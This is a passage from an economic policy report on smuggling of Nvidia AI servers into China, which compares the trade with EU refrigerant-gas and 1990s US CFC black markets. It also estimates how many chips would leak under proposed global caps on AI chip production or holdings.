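| June 2023, eight A100 cards | $160,000 | $80,000 | 27% | 0.8% |
| 2024, H100 server | $400,000 | $290,000 | 18% | 1.3% |
| July 2025, B200 server | $450,000 | $300,000 | 25% | 2% |
| Late 2025, B300 server | $571,000 | $500,000 | 6% | 0.6% |
| April 2026, B300 server | $1m | $550,000 | 41% | 7% |
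| June 2026, B300 server | $1.14m | $550,000 | 49% | 9% |
| October 2026, B300 server | $2.8m | $600,000 | 77% | 28% |
| December 2026, B300 server | $3.14m | $600,000 | 80% | 31% |

*Handling costs are $4,700 a chip throughout. With a US price of $1.2m, the December figures are 61% and 23%.*

Until the end of 2025, smuggling was worthwhile for someone who took prison that seriously only if he lost no more than one or two servers in a hundred. By December 2026, it was worthwhile even if he lost almost a third. Enforcement would have had to become many times more effective during 2026 to keep smuggling as unattractive as before.

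### When enforcement raises smugglers' income

Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman took the argument further in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006). They assume that anyone can enter the trade, so new sellers arrive until the expected profit is zero. In the notation of the smuggler's decision in the first section, where q is the chance of losing a shipment and F the penalty, the price then settles at

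P = (W + k + qF) / (1 − q)

More enforcement raises q or F, and so raises P. The effect on sellers' total revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is between 0 and −1, buyers cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so total spending goes up. Since profits are zero, the extra money pays for risk and for ways of avoiding the police. In that case, more enforcement shrinks the trade but increases the resources it consumes.

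The price of a B300 server rose 5.5-fold, from 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 22 million in December 2026. If enforcement caused the whole increase and the demand curve didn't shift, then with a constant price elasticity of demand e, the new volume is 5.5^e times the old volume. The table starts with 100 servers and uses a US price that rises from $500,000 to $600,000 over the period.

| Elasticity | Servers sold | Buyers' total spending | Smugglers' total gross margin |
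|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | $57m | $7m |
| −0.5 | 43 | $134m | $108m |
| −1 | 18 | $57m | $46m |
| −1.5 | 8 | $24m | $20m |

Smugglers' total gross margin grows in every case. Even if sales fall by 92% and buyers spend less than half as much in total, the margin nearly triples because smugglers buy 92 fewer servers. If the US price in December is $1.2 million, the margin still doubles. The total margin would fall only if the elasticity of demand were more negative than about −2.

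This result depends heavily on how small the margin was at the start. If the calculation started from April's prices instead, the total margin would have grown to 3.2 times its starting level with an elasticity of −0.5 and 1.8 times with −1, and would have hardly changed with −1.5.

Buyers have probably become more sensitive to price as it has risen. The Shenzhen vendor's complaint that high prices kill demand fits this, as does the switch to renting that some companies made in April. If the elasticity was −0.5 at 4 million yuan, it could well be stronger than −1 at 22 million.

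The zero-profit assumption looks wrong for this market, although not all of the gross margin is profit. With one server in ten lost, the formula gives a price of 22 million yuan only if smugglers value the punishment at about $22 million per lost server, or $440 million for a lost consignment of 20. Much of the December premium is more likely scarcity rent, which can last only if newcomers can't easily get servers.

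### Who can enter the trade

A common objection to export controls is that enforcement raises the black-market premium, the higher premium attracts new smugglers, and soon as many chips arrive as before.

In a simple market, new smugglers drawn in by higher prices can undo a large part of the cut in volume, but not all of it. If the volume recovered fully, the price would fall to its old level and they would have no reason to stay. Suppose enforcement halves the number of servers that smugglers would bring in at any given price, and demand has an elasticity of −1. If a 1% price rise brings 1% more supply, the price rises by 41% and the volume falls by 29% instead of 50%. If it brings 3% more supply, the volume falls by 16%.

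The price would not have risen so much if new smugglers could easily have entered the market. If supply grows 1% for each 1% increase in price, enforcement alone could have multiplied the price by 5.5 only by removing 97% of the supply available at any given price. Either newcomers couldn't bring in many servers during 2026, or growing demand caused much of the increase.

New smugglers have undone the controls once before. After the October 2023 rule blocked exports of the A800 and H800 to China, smuggling grew from hundreds of chips to more than a hundred thousand in about a year, and the premium fell. The newcomers had learned to buy through companies in Southeast Asia that could order servers without a licence. This remained cheap to do, so they could stay in business even when prices fell.

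Many people tried to enter the B300 trade in 2026 too. 财经杂志 describes former restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners rushing in. One of them, Zhou Zijie, had made money reselling face-mask material in 2020. In August 2026 he flew to Shenzhen and heard that the owner of some B300s was staying at a hotel. He found 40 or 50 people waiting outside it, and everyone he asked was another middleman. After two months he hadn't completed a deal.

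The closest Zhou came to a deal was with a seller who had one server and would sell it only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. Zhou's commission would have been about 33,500 yuan, or 0.2% of the price of a server in stock that September. Ordinary brokers were competing for commissions this small, so the scarcity rent must have been going to whoever had the servers.

Getting servers is much harder than finding buyers. A supplier who buys for Chinese companies told the magazine that orders through what he called regular channels start at 128 servers and cost hundreds of millions of yuan or more. The prosecutors in Keelung say that buyers of B300s must also be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, and that larger orders bring an inspection. Only a few companies can meet those conditions. Two of them, Megaspeed and the pass-through company in the Supermicro case, account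 for nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases.

The November rule narrowed this further, because a new pass-through company in Malaysia now needs a licence before it can order anything. But with a premium of $2.5 million on each server, a smuggler could pay a great deal to an approved company already in the supply chain, or to one of its employees. The Keelung charges concern people in that position. High prices may therefore increase smuggling more by drawing in a few corrupt insiders than by attracting hundreds of middlemen.

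The evidence is incomplete because new smugglers take months to deliver. Anyone who responded to April's price had to find a supplier, raise money and then wait two or three months for delivery, so the first extra servers should have arrived in the autumn. There weren't enough of them to stop the price from rising. Newcomers attracted by October's price would deliver their first servers in early 2027 at the earliest. By early December the price had held steady for a few weeks, which could mean that new supply was starting to arrive or that buyers were giving up.

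### How much enforcement there is

BIS is small relative to the profits in this market. It has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News. They also enforce the export controls on every other product. Three or four agents at a time had been guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department called these assignments temporary and cited threats against him.

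Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees, including experts on semiconductors and enforcement, had left the Commerce Department in 18 months. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that some also allege the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. The department's inspector general found in the summer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hadn't done enough to keep American goods from reaching China and Russia, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon’s Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed*.

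The department has asked Congress for 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support staff, which would cost nearly $152 million, according to Morning Honey's *Howard Lutnick reportedly used agents meant to stop AI-chip smuggling to China*. The request would more than double the number of agents. Smugglers would gross about the same amount by selling 60 B300 servers at December's prices.

Prosecutors have charged more people than before, though the number is still small. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts eleven people charged in four federal cases since November 2025. The March case against Zheng, Kelly and English brings the total to at least fourteen.

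Even this little policing could have helped to raise a price fivefold, probably because Nvidia can do with one decision what would take BIS thousands of investigations. According to the Commerce and Justice Departments, the government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. RedState reports that the government added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's ban. A few prosecutions that frighten suppliers into refusing doubtful customers can reduce supply far more than seizing chips does.

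This kind of enforcement is also easier to reverse. Nvidia loses revenue from every customer it turns away, and it could add customers back to its list if pressure from the US government eased.

### What Russia pays for restricted goods

Russia is a useful comparison because customs records cover much of its trade in restricted goods, so economists don't have to rely on traders' quotes. Western countries have barred exports of many machines and parts, including electronics, to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian companies now buy many of these goods from China.

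BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, found that the prices of export-controlled goods sold from China to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, while prices of the same goods rose by 9% for other countries. Relative to other buyers, Russian buyers therefore paid about 72% more than before the war. Customs records give the average value of a category rather than the price of a particular machine, so some of that increase may reflect a shift towards better versions of the same product.

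A premium of 72% is higher than the premium Chinese buyers paid for smuggled servers in 2024 and 2025, and far lower than what they paid at the end of 2026. Yet selling most of these goods to Russia breaks no Chinese law, so Chinese exporters risk much less than someone who smuggles Nvidia servers out of Malaysia. They mainly worry that Western governments or banks will cut them off. The Russian case suggests that a fairly high premium can arise and last for years even when sellers face little risk of prison.

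Russia can also choose among many suppliers. Hundreds of factories make bearings, simple chips and machine tools, and if one exporter stops selling, another can take the order, which limits how much any of them can charge. But only Nvidia designs the B300, and only a few companies build servers around it. When those companies become more careful, Chinese buyers can't buy the same machine elsewhere, and the premium can rise far above what Russia has paid.

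## What happened when Europe tightened a quota: smuggled refrigerant gases

Nobody has yet capped the world's supply of AI chips, so we can't use chip prices to learn how smuggling responds when a cap tightens over several years. The European Union has had such a cap since 2015 on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that carry heat in most refrigerators and air conditioners and strongly warm the climate when they leak. As a sharp cut to the cap in 2018 approached, European prices rose to many times the world level, and smugglers began bringing in gas from outside the EU.

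### How the quota shrinks

A 2014 regulation limits how much HFC companies may put on the EU market each year. The limit is set in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which measures the gases' warming effect rather than their weight. A tonne of R134a, common in car air conditioners, counts as 1,430 tonnes of CO2e, while a tonne of R404A, common in supermarket refrigeration, counts as 3,922. The same quota therefore covers almost three times as much R134a as R404A.

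The limit fell to 37% below the baseline in 2018, 55% below in 2021 and 69% below in 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Europe's Most Chilling Crime* (2021). The agency is a British campaign group that wants to eliminate HFCs. The EU gave the quotas away, 89% to existing suppliers and the rest in equal shares to newcomers. The number of companies importing HFCs in bulk rose from 282 in 2015 to 1,675 in 2019.

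The quota applied only within the EU, so Chinese factories could go on making HFCs, and buyers in Turkey or Ukraine could import as much as they liked. US chip controls left a similar gap in Southeast Asia until November 2026.

### The price spike of 2018

In 2015 and 2016 refrigerant prices hardly moved, because companies had stocked up in 2014, before the limits began. The stocks ran low in 2017, and prices rose steeply from the middle of the year. They peaked in early 2018 at 6 to 13 times their original level, according to the European Commission's *On the availability of hydrofluorocarbons on the Union market* (2020). At the end of 2019 equipment makers and service companies were still paying 4 to 6 times the 2015 price.

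World prices stayed roughly level over those years, so the multiples are roughly comparable to the price ratios for chips. At its peak, the refrigerant shortage raised prices more than the chip controls had by December 2026, when the price ratio for a B300 server was about 5.2. The refrigerant prices are also better evidence because they come from regular surveys of several dozen legal companies rather than from black-market traders.

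Europe also had a market price for the right to import the gas, separate from the gas itself. Companies that import air conditioners already filled with gas have to buy authorisations from quota holders, and the price is almost entirely scarcity rent. Some companies reported paying over €40 per tonne of CO2e in 2018, or €57 per kilogram of R134a. At the end of 2019 the price was €1 to €4 per tonne, about the same as in 2015. But equipment importers had saved up two and a half times as many authorisations as they used in 2018, so the fall in price probably exaggerates how much the gas shortage eased.

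### Estimates from 8% to 42% of the quota

In 2019 the Environmental Investigation Agency used customs data to estimate that companies had put HFCs equivalent to 117.5 million tonnes of CO2 on the market in 2018, against a quota of 101.2 million. It didn't have the companies' reports for 2018, so it filled the gaps with assumptions from earlier years. The reports later showed a total of 100.2 million tonnes, just inside the quota, according to the European Commission's *Indications of illegal HFC trade based on an analysis of data* (2019). The agency had overestimated European production by 14.3 million tonnes, nearly as much as the supposed excess.

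This correction doesn't rule out smuggling, since gas that nobody declares appears in neither customs data nor company reports.

Two years later the Environmental Investigation Agency made another comparison, between customs records and the imports companies had reported to the EU's HFC registry. The customs figures were higher by 8.2 million tonnes in 2018 and 9.1 million in 2019. However, the European Commission had used the same customs database for 2018 and found slightly less gas there than in the company reports. Customs categories and company reports treat blended gases differently, so converting weights into CO2e can introduce large errors. The gap the campaigners found was also larger in 2017, before the sharp cut, than in 2018.

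The chemical industry's estimate was much higher. The EFCTC is a trade group that represents the refrigerant makers Arkema, Chemours, Daikin Chemical, Honeywell and Koura. Cooling Post's *Illegal imports a third of the European F-gas quota* reports that Oxera, a consultancy the group hired, found about 19 million tonnes more HFCs leaving China for the EU in 2018 than arriving there. The EFCTC added 15 million tonnes because exports to neighbouring countries had grown unusually fast, and it assumed that this gas was going on to the EU. The total was up to 34 million tonnes, or a third of the quota.

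The group later revised its 2018 figure because of a problem with the data. Cooling Post's *Illegal refrigerant market hit 31MtCO2e in 2019* gives a new maximum of 73 million tonnes for 2018 and 2019 together, which leaves 42 million for 2018.

The EFCTC's members lose sales to smugglers, so they have a reason to favour a high estimate. Oxera warns that trade statistics can't prove illegal trade. The Chinese export figures, which the industry bought from Chinese sources, are particularly doubtful. They show a large gap in 2016, when European prices gave little reason to smuggle, and none in 2017.

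A similar comparison by the Environmental Investigation Agency found a gap of 65,796 tonnes in 2018 and less than 6,000 tonnes in each of the other years from 2016 to 2020. At the average warming effect of 2018 imports, that year's gap would equal 112 million tonnes of CO2e, more than the entire legal quota. An error in the records is much more likely than smuggling on that scale.

| Estimate | Method | Illegal imports (million tonnes CO2e) | Share of quota | Cut in supply, including smuggled gas |
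|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners in 2019, for 2018 | Customs data and assumed production, minus quota | 16.3 | 16% | 27% |
| Campaigners in 2021, for 2018 | Customs imports minus registered imports | 8.2 | 8% | 32% |
| Campaigners in 2021, for 2019 | Customs imports minus registered imports | 9.1 | 9% | 31% |
| Industry in 2020, for 2018 | Chinese exports and growth in neighbouring countries | up to 34 | 33% | 16% |
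| Industry in 2021, for 2018 | The same, with revised data | up to 42 | 42% | 11% |
| Industry in 2021, for 2019 | The same | up to 31 | 31% | 18% |

*The last column compares total supply with the baseline. Without smuggling, the cut would have been 37%.*

At the low end, smuggling undid about a seventh of the planned cut. At the high end it undid about 70%.

In 2021 the campaigners judged that illegal trade overall came to 20% to 30% of legal trade. They cite the industry's estimate in support, so the two figures aren't independent. They also cite a survey in which the regional government of Hessen, Germany, estimated that about 25% of the R134a in the region's car repair shops was illegal. This survey is more useful because it looked at gas in use rather than at trade statistics. But it covers only one region and one of the most heavily smuggled gases, so the illegal share of all HFCs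 was probably lower.

The Commission accepts that smuggling is happening but says the data don't allow an estimate of how much. It has its own interest in the question because it oversees the quota system, and it stresses in both of its reports that the phase-down is working.

### Why prices fell

The Commission attributes the fall in prices after early 2018 to several causes, including stockpiles, substitutes, new sellers and possibly illegal imports. It doesn't say how much each contributed, but a rough calculation can show which were large enough to matter.

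Companies bought heavily in 2017 to prepare for the cut. In Poland they stockpiled four times the country's annual consumption. Across the EU, imports rose from 2016 to 2017 by 12 million tonnes of CO2e according to company reports, or by 26 million according to customs.

| Extra supply in 2018 | Share of quota | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks, from company reports | 12% | 20% |
| Stocks, from customs data | 25% | 36% |
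| Smuggling, campaigners' 2021 estimate | 8% | 14% |
| Smuggling, industry's first estimate | 33% | 43% |

*This assumes that buyers purchase 0.5% less when the price rises by 1%, and that all the extra gas reached users within the year.*

Prices fell by between a third and a half from the peak to the end of 2019. Stockpiles could explain much of the fall. Smuggling could too, but only if the industry's estimate is right and little smuggled gas was on sale at the peak.

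Later prices don't settle the question. The price of R134a rose 45% in the year to mid-2022, according to Cooling Post's *High GWP refrigerant prices continue to rise*. That fits the stockpile explanation, since the stocks would have run down by then and the EU had cut the quota again in 2021. But customs officers had made record seizures in 2020, so a drop in smuggling could have had the same effect.

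Substitutes brought a slower and more lasting change. Between 2015 and 2018, the EU's HFC supply fell by 37% in CO2 equivalent but only 25% by weight. More than a third of the reduction therefore came from switching to gases that warm the climate less. Some supermarkets also moved to carbon dioxide or propane refrigeration, which needs no quota.

Cheap smuggled gas slowed some of these changes. One Romanian trader told undercover investigators that he had dropped a plan to recover used R404A because illegal supplies were so easy to get.

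Stockpiles are probably the main reason prices fell so quickly in 2018, and in 2019 substitutes helped keep them from returning to their peak. Smuggling almost certainly lowered prices further, but the estimates are too far apart to say by how much.

### More seizures and new routes

European authorities seized 118 tonnes of refrigerants in 2018, 220 tonnes in 2019 and 281 tonnes in 2020. The 2019 seizures were equivalent to about 0.4 million tonnes of CO2e, or between 1% and 4% of the amount estimated to have been smuggled that year.

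Smugglers could afford to lose far more. In 2025 a representative of an Italian importer told undercover investigators that investing €200,000 would return about €500,000, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026). At that price ratio of 2.5, a smuggler with no other costs could lose 60% of his shipments and still break even. The claimed return comes from a sales pitch, so it may be too high.

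Enforcement in one country also moved the trade to others. The head of the EU's anti-fraud office said that illegal activity often fell in a country after a seizure there, while smugglers found other routes. Poland made most of the seizures in 2018 and 2019 but reported none in 2020, when Romania had the largest share. By the campaigners' count, seizures in Poland rose from about 112 tonnes in 2018 to 119 in 2019. The Commission, however, had treated a fall in Polish border seizures between those years as evidence that enforcement was working.

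The EU rewrote the regulation in 2024. Newcomers now need three years' experience in the business to get a quota, and customs officers are supposed to check an importer's remaining quota while the goods are at the border. As of February 2026, Belgium may have been the only country that had connected its customs system. National laws must also allow fines of at least five times the market value of the gas. If courts imposed that fine on every smuggler they caught, the break-even loss rate at a price ratio of 2.5 would drop from 60% to 10%, still well above the share authorities seized in 2019.

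Seizures rose from about 250 tonnes in 2023 to 670 in 2024, which could mean better policing, more smuggling or both. The incentive to smuggle will probably grow, since the EU quota is due to fall from about 43 million tonnes of CO2e to 22 million in 2027.

### The same problem in America in the 1990s

The United States had a similar black market in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), older refrigerants that were replaced by HFCs because they damage the ozone layer. The US government taxed CFCs, limited imports and then banned them in 1996, while poorer countries had until 2010 to stop using them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. Cars built for CFCs couldn't use the replacements, so demand for CFCs continued.

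CFCs that cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico sold for $13 to $20 on the American black market, the Minnesota Daily reported. Part of the difference was tax, which by 1994 exceeded 200% of the production cost, according to ACHR News. Officials estimated that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds in one year. Total seizures up to then came to 1.5 million pounds, less than 8% of that estimate.

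At black-market prices, 20 million pounds of refrigerant would have sold for $260 million to $400 million. That is compatible with a United Nations estimate, cited by The Japan Times (2024), that the illegal trade reached $500 million a year worldwide.

### Gas cylinders and AI servers

Some differences between refrigerants and AI chips make chips harder to smuggle, but others make them easier.

| | Refrigerant gas | AI chips |
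|---|---|---|
| Production | Many producers, with cheap supply outside the EU | Very few plants can make the most advanced chips |
| Usual unit | A cylinder of about 12 kg, costing a few hundred euros | A server costing at least half a million dollars |
| Use | In millions of cars, shops and homes | Large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power |
| Tracing after sale | Hard, because the gas goes into equipment and can leak away | Easier, because a chip stays in one piece and runs for years |
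| Legal competition | Legal gas remains on sale at a high price | No legal B300s in China |

A smuggler can split gas into tiny consignments and sell it to thousands of workshops. One trader offered to send cylinders across Europe as luggage on passenger coaches. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips in one place, where inspectors are more likely to find them. Gas smugglers, like Russian importers, can also switch to another supplier if one turns them away.

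But chips are worth far more per kilogram than refrigerants. At December 2026 prices, a smuggled B300 server sold for roughly $20,000 a kilogram, assuming it weighs about as much as a B200 server. Legal R404A costs about €80 a kilogram. A successful delivery of servers can therefore pay for much more elaborate deception than a delivery of refrigerant can.

Smuggled gas also has to be cheaper than legal gas to attract buyers. Italian sellers offered investigators R134a at €28 a kilogram when the legal price was €35. B300 smugglers have no legal competitors in China, so they don't have to undercut a legal price.

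The EU quota differs from a worldwide cap mainly because it doesn't limit supply outside the EU, but that supply is now being restricted too. China now sets production quotas for HFCs, according to SunSirs' *2026 Production Quotas for Second- and Third-Generation Refrigerants Issued in China* (2025), and most developing countries must start reducing their use in 2029. Cooling Post reports that in early 2026 European distributors paid 9.3 times the 2014 price for R134a and 10.8 times for R410A, a common air-conditioning gas. But producer prices on the world market had also risen, to 3 and 6 times their 2014 level. If European and world prices were about equal in 2014, the European price in early 2026 was about 3.1 times the world price for R134a and 1.8 times for R410A. Both ratios are far below those of early 2018, even though the EU quota is much smaller now.

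## How much would leak under a global cap on AI chips

US export controls leave most of the world free to buy AI chips. Several published proposals would limit the chips everywhere, either by cutting production or by restricting who may hold them. No government has adopted one, so any estimate of how much smuggling would follow has to extrapolate from smuggling into China, which takes place under quite different conditions.

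### Capping output or capping holdings

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections of chip factories to check that they keep to an agreed cap on output or make only authorised designs. It also lists shutting down particular factories, which satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm.

The most detailed draft treaty caps chip holdings instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks such an AI could cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 calculations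 and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. Factories could go on making chips, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility.

That limit is low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. One eight-GPU B300 server, which Shenzhen traders were quoting at 22 million yuan, provides about 20 H100e, enough to exceed the limit.

To stop smuggling, Scher and colleagues would track every new chip from the factory onwards and have intelligence agencies and police find the chips that already exist. They argue that existing chips would still matter even if new chips soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each of the two powers would assume the other was hiding chips. They concede that the political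 will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sets out similar controls. Inspectors would follow each chip through testing and packaging until it is installed in a controlled facility. The regime would refuse transfers to outsiders by default, and any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production.

### What a supplier would gain

At present a smuggler buys a server at the legal price W and sells it for P. Under a global cap there is no open market in which a stranger can pay W, so the chip has to come from somebody who already holds or makes it. The condition for a profitable deal becomes

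(1 − q)P − V − k − qF > 0

where V is what the chip is worth to that supplier. The other terms are as before: q is the chance of losing the shipment, k the handling cost and F the punishment.

For a secret factory, V is just the cost of making the chip, which is far below the price. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs between $5,700 and $7,300 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. In December 2026, sellers were asking Chinese buyers for about $390,000 per B300, including its share of the server. If a secret factory could make the chips at all, it could therefore earn a larger margin than any smuggler does today.

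For a licensed data centre, V is what the chip would earn in lawful use, and an output cap would raise it. Suppose the cap cuts output to a tenth and licensed buyers have a price elasticity of −1. The legal price of a $600,000 server then rises to $6 million, so its owner has no reason to sell it illegally for $3 million, five times the present American price. Very high prices under an output cap don't by themselves mean more smuggling, because they also make chips more valuable to keep. The incentive to smuggle depends on how much more an excluded user would pay than a licensed one.

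A cap on holdings works differently. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A ban on large training runs would end some of the research use at every big developer, which might well make chips cheaper than they are now. Chips would be easy to buy but hard to gather in one place without anyone noticing. Someone determined to do banned training might pay far more for a chip than it would earn in permitted work.

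### Leakage from the 2025 figures

We estimate world output in 2025 at about 14.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's table of chip sales by quarter adds up to 9.7 million for the first nine months. The table covers only part of the last quarter, so we use the figure of about 4.5 million from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments by maker. The two sources disagree about Amazon's chips, but using the higher figure would add only about 1% to the year's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, though that applies to individual chips and quarters.

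Smugglers brought an estimated 480,000 H100e into China that year, or 3.4% of world output. The table shows leakage, the smuggled share of one year's capped output, under three caps. It gives what leakage would be if smugglers still got 480,000 H100e a year (middle column) or still got 3.4% of output (last column).

| World output per year | Leakage if the amount stays the same | H100e smuggled if the share stays the same |
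|---|---|---|
| 14.2 million (2025, no cap) | 3.4% (1.3% to 9%) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| 7.1 million (one half) | 7% (3% to 18%) | 240,000 (94,000 to 640,000) |
| 1.4 million (one tenth) | 34% (13% to 91%) | 48,000 (19,000 to 130,000) |
| 142,000 (one hundredth) | 340% (130% to 910%) | 4,800 (1,900 to 13,000) |

*The ranges use the 90% interval of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and ignore the uncertainty in world output.*

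If the cap cut chip production to one hundredth, smugglers would need more than three times the factories' output to keep smuggling the same amount. They could do so only by drawing on chips sold before the cap.

Neither assumption is a forecast, though smuggling in 2024 and 2025 fits a constant share of output much better than a constant amount. The same sales table gives output of about 1.3 million H100e for 2023 and 5.3 million for 2024. Smugglers moved perhaps hundreds of chips in 2023, and even the top of the estimated range, 5,000 chips, is less than 0.4% of that year's output. The share jumped to about 3.0% in 2024, after Chinese companies lost access to the A800 and H800, and was 3.4% in 2025, even though output nearly tripled. But the estimates for 2024 and 2025 are very uncertain, and output was growing throughout, so we can't infer from them what smugglers would do if output fell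 by nine-tenths.

The buyers might also change. Under MIRI's draft treaty, China would be a founding member, and the companies that bought smuggled servers in 2025 could lawfully hold chips in monitored data centres. Most of the 480,000 H100e went to buyers who would no longer need smugglers, at least for ordinary work. The remaining customers would want chips for work the treaty bans, and nobody knows how many of them there would be.

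A fixed cap would also meet a smaller share of demand each year if demand keeps growing. Epoch AI finds that sales of computing power have grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. On that trend, the world would buy about 47 million H100e in 2026, and a cap at half of 2025 output would meet 15% of that demand.

### Governments as buyers

Most known smugglers are entrepreneurs who want to make money and fear prison. Governments would be much harder to deter. In 2023, CNAS drew a comparison with Iran and North Korea, which built their nuclear programmes with smuggled goods that also had civilian uses. A government can pay more than a start-up and can put the chips in a guarded building with its own power supply. Foreign prosecutors can't imprison a government, so for a government, F in the formula is mostly the risk of sanctions.

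Scher and colleagues worry about this threat from both countries outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects inside it. They designed the draft's verification and enforcement measures to counter both, but admit that it's hard to predict how well these would work. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a project themselves.

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. As MIRI notes, people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the weapons without signing it and North Korea did so after leaving. Four failures in more than fifty years is a respectable record, but MIRI's agreement would need a better one because a single successful project would defeat it.

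Which countries join the cap may matter more than smuggling. The sales table puts the Chinese company Huawei's 2025 output at about 530,000 H100e, more than the central estimate for smuggling that year, though Epoch AI warns that its error margins for Huawei are loose. If China stayed outside the cap and kept making its own chips, stopping all smuggling would remove less than half of the computing power that escaped the cap from these two sources.

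### The chips already sold

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Without a cap, new production would soon be much larger than this stock. With output capped at 1.4 million a year, producing another 20 million would take about 14 years, so the old chips would remain most of the world's supply for a long time.

The chips would also stay useful. According to the think tank IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H100's generation, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at 3 to 6 years, but that is partly because owners replace chips when better ones come out. With few new chips on sale, owners would probably run the old ones until they broke. CNAS roughly estimated that 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year. At that rate, about 60% would still work after ten years.

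However, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could start with these five companies, which have strong reasons to keep good records. The remaining 29%, about 5.8 million H100e, would be harder to inspect, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns it.

Some AI chips are already hidden, including those smuggled into China, which are estimated to equal 660,000 H100s in computing power. Even if smuggling stopped when a cap began, these chips would be missing from any registry unless their owners declared them.

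### Few factories

The case for a low leakage rate is strongest for chip production. Only a handful of factories, packaging plants and suppliers of advanced memory and lithography machines exist, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out, and a secret factory can't produce frontier chips today because it would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that secretly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult. It rates factory inspections, with cameras, staff interviews and stock audits, as highly feasible within a year.

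AI chip production is already concentrated in a few factories, but that didn't prevent smuggling. The smuggled Nvidia chips came from those factories and went missing after a legal sale. Monitoring the factories stops undeclared production, which has never been the problem, and gives inspectors a complete list of new chips, but they then have to track every chip on it.

If researchers learn over time to do more with less hardware, a treaty will have to limit smaller clusters and simpler chips, which a secret factory could make. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that hidden data centres would become a harder problem than secret factories well before then, because a factory is bigger and easier to find than the cluster it supplies.

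A cap would also let governments decide who gets the chips. The five large companies accounted for a little over 55% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If smuggled chips are nearly all Nvidia's and none come from those five, smugglers took about 12% of the Nvidia chips sold to other buyers. An agreement that sent all new chips to the five companies would end those other sales, but it would be hard to negotiate. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join, and chips could be smuggled out of each country that receives some.

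### Registering and inspecting chips

A registry would record the owner and location of every chip. CNAS proposed one for exported chips in 2023, with random checks: an owner would have to post the selected chip to a nearby US office at short notice, and staff would check its identity and look for tampering. The number of checks needed is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

where S is the number of registered chips, N the number missing and p the probability of finding at least one of the missing ones. To have a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips out of a million have gone, inspectors need to check only 229.

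A tight cap would require more checks. With 20 million registered chips and only 1,000 missing, the formula gives about 46,000. At CNAS's assumed $200 per check, they would cost about $9 million before fixed costs, which is small next to the value of the chips. Large thefts from licensed data centres would be hard to hide from such a system for long.

However, the sampling only finds registered chips, so it misses any that smugglers moved before the registry began or that an owner never declared. Noticing a gap also doesn't recover the missing chips. Nvidia counted about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, but Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 are.

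Inspectors can also be fooled, as the replica servers in the Supermicro case suggest. MIRI's draft would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, so replicas would be much harder to pass off than they were with visiting auditors.

### No legal market and no lawful transit country

Traders in China can now advertise smuggled servers openly. Under a global cap, resale outside the monitored system would be illegal in every member country, and sellers would lose the online listings and shops where they find customers. Epoch AI assumes about four-fifths of smuggled chips pass through brokers, so this would disrupt most of the current trade.

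A global cap would also remove most of the evidence about smuggling. Reporters could record prices in Shenzhen because traders were willing to talk, and there would be fewer quotes if the trade were illegal everywhere. Drug buyers still find sellers even though drugs are illegal almost everywhere, so a fall in reported chip smuggling might partly mean that people were hiding it better.

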